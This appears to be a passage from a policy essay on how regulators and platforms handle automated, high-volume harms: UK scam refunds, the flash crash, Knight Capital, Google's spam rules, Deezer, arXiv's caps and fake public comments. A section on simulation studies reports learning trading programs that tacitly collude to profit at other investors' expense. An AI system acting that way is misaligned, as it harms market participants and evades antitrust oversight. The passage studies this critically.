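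Average refund rates also hide large differences between firms. After the rule took effect, Frontier calculated rates from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. Part of the gap reflects how firms keep their records and how many of their customers' losses fall outside the rule. Part of it also reflects how firms judge claims. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because the customer had not taken enough care, while others rejected none on that ground. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

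### Why the banks report rising fraud

UK Finance (2026) reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, whereas Frontier reported a fall of 21%. UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, and Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the claims that firms closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule. When Frontier rearranged its data by claim date and excluded investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

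UK Finance (2026) replied that recording scams by payment date under-reports investment and romance fraud, because victims can take months or years to realise what has happened. The objection has merit, since Frontier's six-month window covered 80% of the reported value in 2023 and losses are growing fastest in the missing fifth. Investment fraud claims rose by 40% in 2025, to £221.5 million.

The delay explains less as time passes. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that APP losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, and that cases rose 25%. About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive. Buyers tend to notice within weeks, so these cases are unlikely to date from before October 2024. Frontier also found that the number of scam payments rose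 again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small purchases.

However, the annual comparison makes the recent trend look worse than it is. The growth rates imply losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025 and £317 million in the second, so losses in the first half of 2026 were level with the previous six months. The number of cases was almost flat too. The regulator's count of refundable claims, which uses a narrower definition, has also been fairly steady since autumn 2025. Scams most likely fell around the time the rule was introduced, rose again during 2025 and then levelled off, though nobody knows how common they would be without the rule.

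These figures can't show how much of the change is due to AI, because firms sort claims by the story the scammer told, such as a purchase, an investment or a romance, not by the tools the scammer used. Impersonation of banks, the police and other organisations, which seems an obvious use for cloned voices, fell in 2025, with losses down 12%.

### The routes that stayed outside

The refund rule covers payments sent by particular routes to a UK account that the victim doesn't control. An investment scammer can get round this by having the victim open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, move savings into it and then send the coins to the scammer. The bank transfer goes to a genuine company, often to an account in the victim's own name, and the theft happens later, on a system the rule doesn't cover. The deception is the same as in a refundable scam, but the victim has no right to a refund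 under the rule.

Frontier estimates, by scaling up data from 13 firms, that scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The growth began in the second quarter of 2023, well before the rule, so displacement can explain only part of it. Most firms' data include these payments, so the 21% fall already accounts for much of the crypto growth.

The evidence for displacement is stronger for international transfers. Losses were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Most of the people Frontier consulted thought scammers were changing their methods and moving at least some fraud to other kinds of payment. Even if displacement caused the whole £39 million increase, it would offset only about half of the £73 million fall, so the evidence so far suggests that the rule did more than push the same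 fraud abroad.

The consumer group Which? (2026) also noted a sharp rise in scams that used transfers within the same bank, which the compulsory scheme does not cover because the money never passes through Faster Payments. If the fake son in Leeds gave his mother an account at her own bank, she would have no right to a refund under the scheme, even though her bank would hold the records of both accounts.

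These gaps arose independently of AI, because the regulator replaced a category based on who sent the money with one based largely on the payment route, which scammers can choose.

### Small sums

A bank sees only the scam attempts that lead to a payment. In the earlier example, a million calls produce 1,000 payments, and the bank has to judge only those payments. Extra calls cost scammers almost nothing, but this strains payment checks much less than police work, because failed calls don't add to the bank's workload.

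The excess, which lets firms decline to refund the first £100 of a loss, discourages trivial claims and gives customers a reason to be careful, but it leaves uncovered the small losses that cheap automation is most likely to multiply. A criminal who takes £90 from each of 10,000 people makes £900,000, and a firm that always applies the excess refunds none of it, so blocking the payments saves the firm nothing in refunds. In the regulator's survey, the most common cases were purchase scams of under £200. Frontier found that firms outside the old voluntary code applied the excess in 93% of cases, and code members in 53%.

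### Who else should pay

UK banks now make much the same complaint as American ones, that they are paying for crimes that begin elsewhere. The trade body UK Finance reports that 66% of APP cases in 2025 started online and 17% through phone calls and texts. Phone and text scams were larger on average, accounting for 28% of losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* calls for the communications regulator, Ofcom, to put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, and for technology and telecoms companies to contribute money.

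Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost of refunds with platforms, but the argument for sharing it doesn't depend on their motives. The UK refund rule gave payment firms a new incentive to look for mule accounts. It gives no similar incentive to a platform that earns money from carrying a fake investment advertisement.

The EU has been moving towards a narrower duty to refund victims, while holding more kinds of companies responsible. Under the Payment Services Regulation that its negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025, a bank would have to refund customers who pay a scammer posing as that bank, if they report the fraud to the police and the bank. Someone who paid a scammer posing as their son would not qualify on that ground, and the FTC's impersonation rule doesn't cover that scam either. But an online platform that left fraudulent content up after learning of it would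 be liable to the banks that had refunded the victims.

In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to consult in December 2026 on clearer guidance about customer care and transfers between a person's own accounts. It will also ask how to collect yearly data on the platforms that scammers use most. It expects to publish its decisions in May 2027.

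## Automated trading: manipulation charges and limits on speed

Fraud law and refund rules both address deception, but most of the trading behind the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was lawful. US share prices fell 5–6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The crash did not involve generative AI, but few cases show the harm from automated speed and volume so clearly. Regulators responded by prosecuting one trader for manipulation and by setting limits on orders and price moves that apply whatever a trader's motive.

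### How the market fell

The fall began in E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated. According to their staff's account, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect shares it already held. Its software sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The staff did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that it had been widely reported as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

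High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the early selling and then began trading contracts with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This was dangerous because the selling software sold more as volume rose, as if higher volume meant more buyers. If traders pass the same 100 contracts around ten times, recorded volume rises by 1,000 and the software sells another 90, even though no new buyer has arrived.

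By 2:45:28 waiting buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and many of them came from small investors.

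This was almost purely a scale harm. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The intermediaries that week, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, summarises the research as showing that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

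### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years later, in April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, on US charges of spoofing. A spoofer places large orders to sell, intending to cancel them. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and the spoofer profits from the dip. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's orders "directly contributed" to the crash, and that they made up well over 20% of all visible E-mini sell orders that day, according to JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2016).

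Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In a settlement with the CFTC, he admitted manipulating E-mini prices on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, as Hedgeweek reported. A court ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in gains, and banned him from trading for life. The original criminal charges carried up to 380 years in prison. Sarao helped the government identify other cheats, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention on top of the four months he had spent in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

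How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still disputed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one, where Sarao's orders sat. They found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and later price moves, and judged it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash. An expert working for the CFTC had concluded that large imbalances of this kind significantly affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues also conceded that they could not rule out that he contributed in one way, with trading programs reacting to the distant orders and other traders leaving the market.

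A commentary from IHS Markit compared Sarao's orders, put at $170–200 million, with the $4.1 billion sale and likened him to a looter in a blackout. The market did not crash on the other days he admitted manipulating it, which supports this view. But the same reasoning weakens the case against the big sale, because firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens of similar trades a year without trouble, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Most likely, the sale hit an already nervous market with few buyers, and Sarao made a small difference at most.

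A manipulation charge depends on the intention behind an order, and Sarao intended to deceive other traders whether or not his orders moved the index. Intent matters because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. The case also improved enforcement. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, Sarao showed investigators how to spot cheats, the government reprogrammed its detection software, and prosecutors charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing. But the manipulation category did not cover the fund company or the high-frequency traders, because they had deceived nobody.

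### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

A broker can violate the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010 and in force from 2011, without deceiving anyone. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, brokers with direct access to an exchange must check orders before sending them. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors or duplicates. It is a volume rule, like a platform's cap on uploads, except that each broker sets its own limits. The broker violates the rule if its controls are missing or inadequate.

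Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software was trying to fill 212 customer orders. A known coding defect stopped it from recognising when it had filled them, so it kept sending more orders. According to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013), it sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight traded 397 million shares, lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

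Nobody at Knight intended this, and the firm itself suffered most of the harm, so a manipulation charge would have been hopeless. Under the Market Access Rule, the SEC only had to look at the firm's controls. It found that Knight, in its review, had mostly listed existing safeguards and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. A check that compared outgoing orders with the 212 customer orders would probably have stopped the unintended orders within seconds. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

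The penalty came to $3 per unintended order, or about what Knight lost every 70 seconds. It can't have added much to what Knight had already learned from the losses. The better argument for the rule is that it lets the SEC act against a firm with poor controls before an accident, and protects other traders from the firm's mistakes. But the rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's software failed, so the legal duty alone was not enough to prevent the accident.

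The rule would not have prevented the flash crash either. It covers securities, not futures. Even if it had covered futures, it would not have stopped the big E-mini sale, because the sale was deliberate and the seller could afford it.

### Do trading pauses work?

A trading pause acts on the price, so it applies to honest orders, mistakes and manipulation alike. In 2010, E-mini prices stabilised as soon as the five-second pause ended, but Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause was the only cause. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay hit 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may still have been necessary. The two events happened moments apart, so one day's data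 cannot separate their effects.

A clearer weakness was that the pause covered only one futures contract. Accenture shares fell to a cent more than three minutes after the pause ended. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced them with a system called limit up-limit down. This system blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, which would have prevented the one-cent Accenture trades. It also pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

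The new system was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders value these funds using the prices of the shares they hold, which was difficult while some of those shares were paused. Several funds fell much further than their holdings. Pauses can stop absurd prices in one share, but hundreds of them at once can make other prices less reliable.

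A market can also slow everyone down all the time. Aldridge describes continuous trading as an arms race. When news arrives, the fastest firm trades against prices that others haven't yet updated, so every firm has to buy speed even though they would all be better off if none did. One remedy is to collect orders over a short interval and fill them together at a single price, which makes a microsecond's head start worthless.

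Taiwan's stock exchange worked roughly this way until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Aldridge reviews a study of the switch, which found that trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, though fast traders gained most and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. A permanent speed limit therefore has drawbacks on every ordinary day, while a pause has them only on the rare days when it applies.

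### Trading programs that collude without agreeing

All these limits are based on the assumption that the danger is too much trading, but *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a harm that comes from trading too little.

In the simulations, a few speculators who know what an asset is really worth trade against investors who don't, and a market maker sets the price. If the speculators buy heavily, the price jumps towards the true value and their profit shrinks. Together they would earn most if they all traded lightly, like a cartel, but each can make more in the short run by trading more heavily than the others.

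Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a standard form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every trade size in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often over time. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Their only inputs are past prices, the asset's past and current value, and their own profits.

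The programs ended up colluding anyway. Dou and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. In one calm market, 1,000 simulation runs averaged about 0.75. Profits were roughly 10% above the competitive level, compared with about 13% for a perfect cartel. Prices became less accurate and the market less liquid, so trades moved prices more.

Two mechanisms produced the collusion. When random trading was light, the programs learned to trade gently unless the last price had moved a lot, in which case they traded hard. When the researchers forced one program to trade hard for one period, it made an extra profit, but in the next period both programs traded hard and lost money. The collusion disappeared when the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs.

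When random trading was heavy, the programs stopped reacting to one another but still traded cautiously because of bad luck. Suppose a bold trade is worth 10 on average and a cautious one 8, with α at 0.1, and ignore future profits. If a program has the right estimates and the bold trade loses 90, its estimate for that trade drops to 0. The program then almost never tries the bold trade again, so the estimate stays too low. If the bold trade instead makes 110, the estimate rises to 20, but the program keeps making that trade, and ordinary results bring the estimate back towards 10. Because unlucky errors last longer than lucky ones, the programs drift towards caution, and each profits from the others' caution.

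Antitrust enforcers look for communication or a shared intention, as Dou and colleagues note, and neither is present here. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is strong for the second mechanism, since a human trader who gives up a strategy after one terrible day has done nothing wrong. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would not call this mechanism collusion. The first mechanism is harder to dismiss because it has the structure of a cartel that punishes cheats, but a prosecutor would still have no agreement to prove. Changing the label would not remove the cost to other investors.

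Volume rules do not help, because programs that trade too little never hit a cap or set off a pause. Limiting what the programs can store might stop the first kind of collusion, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the second. In both kinds of market they studied, the programs' profits moved closer to the competitive level once there were more than a handful of programs, which suggests more competition as a remedy instead.

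They describe the study as a proof of concept, and it is far from showing that real trading firms collude, because the market is simplified and Q-learning is an old, basic method. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern method in a simulated market with two identical sellers. Programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations learned punishments made it unprofitable to undercut the other seller for one round. Completing 50,000 rounds would take 137 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but about 14 hours for a program that acts once a second.

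### What firms say about AI and what it does

The SEC has had more success with a much older category, false statements to investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that Delphia had not used AI and its clients' data to choose investments, as it had claimed. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when human contractors did the work.

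The category suited these cases well because the SEC needed only a claim and the facts that contradicted it, not a definition of AI. In cases against investment advisers, it often does not have to prove intent to deceive. It brought the Nate case under a new administration that was dropping other plans for AI, which suggests the category has support from both parties.

In July 2023 the SEC had tried to regulate what the systems do, proposing a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology, including AI, in dealing with investors. A trading app can learn which prompts make customers trade more, and the firm may earn more from those trades whether or not the customers do. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the SEC wanted to stop firms from using such tools to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors. Firms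 would have had to eliminate or neutralise these conflicts of interest.

Supporters could argue that an app can put the same pressure on a million customers at almost no extra cost and refine it with every response. The main US conduct standard for brokers applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and a well-timed notification may not count as one.

The proposal's definition of the technology was easy to criticise because it was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. It included any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method" that firms use to predict or guide investment behaviour, as quoted in Shu Firm's *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back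 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would have to issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The critics were right about the definition, but a narrower one could have fixed the problem. The SEC could have left technology out of the definition and covered any system that a firm tunes to increase its own income at its customers' expense.

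The misstatement cases corrected what firms said. Delphia could have complied by deleting a few sentences from its marketing, without changing how it invested anyone's money. Honest descriptions help customers who read them, but a broker whose app pushes people to trade too much can avoid a misstatement case by describing the app accurately or by not mentioning AI.

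## Mass-produced pages, songs, papers and public comments

An exchange can limit trading speed because it sees every order and knows which firm sent it. Search engines, music services and research archives also see everything that people submit to them. Several have changed their rules since generative AI made it almost free to produce another page, song or paper, though the conditions that trigger those rules differ considerably. US agencies that seek public comment on proposed rules have a harder problem, because they are supposed to want as many people as possible to comment.

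### Google stops asking how a page was made

A web page with advertising earns money only if people find it, and many people find pages through Google. Spammers therefore publish large numbers of pages with little content, each matching something people search for.

For years Google handled mass-produced pages under a policy on "automatically-generated content". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that this policy treated the use of automation, including generative AI, as spam if the main purpose was to manipulate search rankings. On 5 March 2024 Google replaced it with a policy on "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating Search rankings and not helping users". The new policy typically covers large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value to readers, "no matter how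 it's created".

Google's rule depended on a page's purpose both before and after the change. Google stopped requiring that pages be produced automatically and began requiring that they be produced in quantity, so the rule now has a different result for some kinds of page.

| What someone publishes | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 near-empty pages that software wrote to attract searches | Spam | Spam |
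| The same 10,000 pages, written by low-paid freelancers | Not covered | Spam |
| The same pages, drafted by software and tidied up by freelancers | Arguable | Spam |
| One page that software wrote to attract searches | Spam | Not covered |
| 10,000 automated pages of local bus times that people use | Allowed | Allowed |

Google explained that it isn't always clear whether software alone produced a low-quality page. A publisher could pay someone to change a few sentences and then argue that a person had written the page. That argument gets easier to make as AI writing improves, but counting pages is no harder. Dickinson's advice to avoid rules about techniques worked well here, and Google reached the same conclusion because it could no longer prove which technique a publisher had used.

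Google gives publishers matching advice on generative AI. They may use it for research or to structure original work, but generating many pages without adding value may break the policy.

Google can lower the ranking of a site that violates the policy or remove it from the results. One decision about a site can cover 10,000 pages, so enforcement falls behind more slowly than it would if Google judged each page separately. The spammer can start again with a new web address, but a $10 address used for 10,000 pages adds only a tenth of a cent per page.

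A new site lacks the reputation that helps a page rank, though, so some spammers buy the lapsed address of a respected site. In 2013, according to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, a spammer took over the address of the *Online Journalism Review* and filled it with links to products. Google banned this practice on the same day in March 2024, along with placing spam on someone else's respected site. Without these two bans, much of the spam would probably have moved to addresses that already had a good reputation.

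### Judging purpose from the outside

Google can't see why someone published a page, so it has to infer the purpose from the page itself. It employs people to rate search results, and its guidelines for them cover both scaled content abuse and pages with little effort, originality or added value. The ratings are mostly judgements about quality, and they help Google test its ranking systems but don't directly change a site's position. A hobbyist who puts 3,000 machine-translated recipes online for fellow enthusiasts may look just like a spammer, despite having a different motive.

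The policy also doesn't say how many pages count as "many". If Google published a number, spammers would stay just below it. Without one, an honest publisher with a large site can't be sure of complying.

Site owners can appeal a manual penalty, but Google reviews the appeal itself. Its interests are mixed, because bad results drive searchers away, but spam sites often make their money through Google's advertising tools, as Nieman Lab points out. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under its ban on spam hosted by respected sites. Some publishers earn income from pages supplied by commercial partners and dispute that these pages are spam. Google has the same power to judge and demote pages under its scaled content policy.

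Google expected its ranking changes, together with earlier work, to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, and later reported a 45% reduction. Both figures come from Google's own evaluations, which outsiders cannot repeat.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Outside measurements from 2025 rely on software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The marketing firm Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 from a public web archive. It found that the share of new articles written mostly by AI had reached about half by late 2024 and then levelled off. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some AI text in 74% of them. Only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written, so most of the pages were mixtures. That supports Google's decision to stop relying on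 distinguishing automated from human work.

AI articles seem to be much rarer in search results. Graphite found that only 14% of the articles in Google's results were mostly AI-written. In a test, its detector had wrongly flagged about 4% of human articles. That error rate would account for roughly a quarter of the 14%, though it would barely affect the estimate for the whole web.

We would expect the gap between half and 14% if Google were filtering successfully, but also if most AI articles were on new sites that nobody links to, which would rank badly under any policy. Both firms measured how articles were written, which Google had decided to ignore, rather than scaled content abuse. The 14% therefore includes useful articles written with AI and excludes worthless ones written by people.

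### Deezer: a label for technique and a penalty for fake listening

Deezer, a French music streaming service, instead treats the way a song was made as a reason to act. Its detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, says fairly plain signal processing was enough to find these traces for most generators. He sees the problem as scripts that make songs by the thousand and upload them in batches.

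Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to the company's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). At three minutes each, a day's tracks would take one person more than six months to hear, so moderation by ear isn't feasible. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million. It also plans to add a switch before the end of the year that lets listeners remove AI music from search results.

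AI-generated tracks are numerous but account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent in 2025. If that proportion still holds, plays of AI tracks by real people make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

Streaming services divide a pool of royalties according to plays, so someone who has bots play a song takes money from every other musician. Venable (2026), a law firm, cites a 2026 guilty plea in a scheme worth more than $8 million that used bots to stream AI-generated songs. When prosecutors charged the defendant, a North Carolina musician, in 2024, they said about 1,040 automated accounts each played around 636 songs a day, or some 661,000 plays in total. At half a cent a play, that brought in about $3,300 a day.

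The scheme needed many songs. An unknown song with 661,000 plays a day would attract attention immediately, but spread over 100,000 songs, the same plays come to fewer than seven each. Before generative AI, a fraudster had to get hold of that many recordings. AI makes it easier to hide fake plays by spreading them over many songs, much as robocallers avoid detection by spreading calls over many numbers.

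The older category of streaming fraud handles most of this well. It covers any fake play, whoever or whatever made the song, and Deezer refuses to pay royalties on manipulated streams of any kind. In the formula for an abuser's gain, this reduces v to zero for every fake play that Deezer catches. In July 2026, Deezer also began taking down AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* reports that Deezer had previously only excluded manipulated plays from its royalty calculations.

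Deezer's six-month rule and its fraud rule work better together than either would alone. One play is enough to keep a track online under the six-month rule, but an uploader with 100,000 unwanted songs would need bots to supply those plays, and Deezer could then remove the songs for fraud.

It is harder to justify applying the six-month rule only to AI music. Before the surge in AI uploads, Deezer (2023) found that 97% of its uploaders accounted for only 2% of streams. Hobbyists' little-played songs take up the same space and clutter the same searches. Deezer could reply that amateurs want their songs to be heard, and that no person records thousands of them in a week. A limit on unplayed tracks per uploader would capture that difference without mentioning AI.

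Labels also help listeners choose, even where there is no fraud. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not pick out the AI songs in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that a year later, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data put the share who did at 57%. These listeners may well enjoy the songs, but they can't choose based on a difference they can't hear, and 72% said they wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music.

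A technical trigger needs a good detector, and Deezer (2026) claims 99.8% accuracy. If that means the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of human recordings, and 90,000 human tracks arrived on a busy day, Deezer would mislabel 180 of them, or more than 65,000 in a year at that rate. Those tracks would disappear from recommendations. The detector also recognises only fully generated music, and the boundary between human and generated music will blur if more musicians sing over generated backing. In the 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well, which would require Deezer to decide how much assistance counts.

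Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits when people see AI music as a fraud problem. It also claims that uploaders' main purpose is fraud, but its numbers don't show this, because the 85% is a share of plays, not of tracks or uploaders. Most of the 42 million tracks may have had no plays, and people surely made some of them for fun.

An uploader whom Deezer excludes can still earn money elsewhere. Several rival services rely on labels and distributors to tag AI-made songs voluntarily, and a fraudster will leave the tag off. Spotify has removed tracks on a larger scale, more than 75 million in a year, but under a rule against spam.

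### arXiv counts papers

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before other experts have formally reviewed them for a journal. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is a genuine piece of research in the right field. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's announcement of its new policy. The last of those months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

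From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris explains that before AI there was a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators held back the few people who went well beyond it. That limit was what Surden calls a latent structural constraint. Nobody had needed a rule for everyone, because writing a paper took months. arXiv has now replaced that constraint with a numerical cap, which it describes as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

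It had tried narrower triggers first:

- **Type of paper.** In late 2025 it began to require prior peer review for review articles and opinion pieces in computer science. 404 Media reports that arXiv called this stricter enforcement of old rules.
- **Who is submitting.** Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address used to be enough.
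- **Evidence of carelessness.** In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model had written. Examples that FlowingData (2026) quotes include references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes.

None of these depends on whether AI wrote the paper, which arXiv allows as long as the authors disclose it and the work meets its standards. The ban is especially simple to apply, since an invented reference is easy to prove and hard to excuse. But it only catches people who don't proofread. It would miss an accurate but trivial paper, even if it were one of 30 from the same author.

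Gault (2026) reports that arXiv was seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors slicing one study into several papers. Its editorial advisory chair, Thomas Dietterich, said that a fairly small share of authors submitted many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay everyone else's work by days or weeks. CERN Courier adds that rejections had risen, and that the number of papers held back for closer inspection had risen faster. This is a scale harm because a moderator can reject any one thin paper in a few minutes, but there are now too many for the volunteers to handle.

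### Objections to the cap

The day after the announcement, Prachee Avasthi, a scientist who campaigns for open publishing, attacked the policy in a blog post. Avasthi (2026) argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against them, but the cap applies to everyone in every field. The cap also counts each submission only against the person who clicks "submit", so a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can have its clients take turns submitting. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large research collaborations to do the same.

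Counting every author would close this gap, but a professor with ten students would use up the allowance on the first two papers, and the other students would have to wait. Rotating submitters is also harder than it looks for a paper mill that relies on newcomers, because the January rule requires each new submitter to have an endorsement. Without that rule, the cap would have very little effect.

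The cap of two papers a month allows 24 a year, more than almost anyone writes without help, but it can delay honest researchers who finish several papers at once. Avasthi mentions a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. The laboratory can post two papers now and the third next month, which is a minor nuisance unless a rival is about to publish. arXiv could remove most of the problem by letting unused allowance build up, so that someone who has submitted nothing for six months could post several papers at once without exceeding the current yearly total.

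A rejected paper also counts toward the limit of two. Avasthi thinks this will make authors hold back unusual or early work. The rule makes sense if the aim is to ration moderators' attention, since a rejected paper takes at least as much of it as an accepted one, but it is less fair to authors whose papers were wrongly rejected.

Avasthi's most serious objection is that honest scientists are getting faster too. Someone with AI agents running analyses overnight can go from a question to a result in days, so a limit that suits the old pace will leave the public record behind the science. Avasthi would prefer to have machines do more of the checking and to favour papers that come with their data, code and working history. Honest researchers already have these, while faking them for thousands of empty papers takes a lot of work. If it worked, this approach would target empty papers better than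 the cap does. But it suits laboratory experiments much better than mathematics or theoretical physics, where there may be no data to attach and the argument is the whole work.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. October is normally busier than September, and in 2024 submissions rose by about a sixth, from 20,569 to roughly 24,000, so the smaller rise may mean that the cap held some papers back. One month isn't enough to tell, especially as authors who had papers ready may have submitted them before the cap took effect.

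The cap doesn't limit the total, however, because it doesn't limit the number of submitters. At two papers each, 21,076 people could have submitted everything that arrived in October. The proposed limit of three political calls per group has the same weakness, since it doesn't limit the number of groups. The cap can still do what Dietterich wanted, which is to stop a few people from taking up most of the queue. Whether it has depends on how many papers the busiest submitters send and how much moderator time they take, and neither can be worked out from the monthly total.

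### Eighteen million fake comments

Before issuing a rule, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment, consider the comments and answer the significant points. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

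Fake comments came from both sides. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Marketing firms were supposed to find real supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards, but several submitted people's names and addresses without their consent. A 19-year-old student sent more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under names that software had made up.

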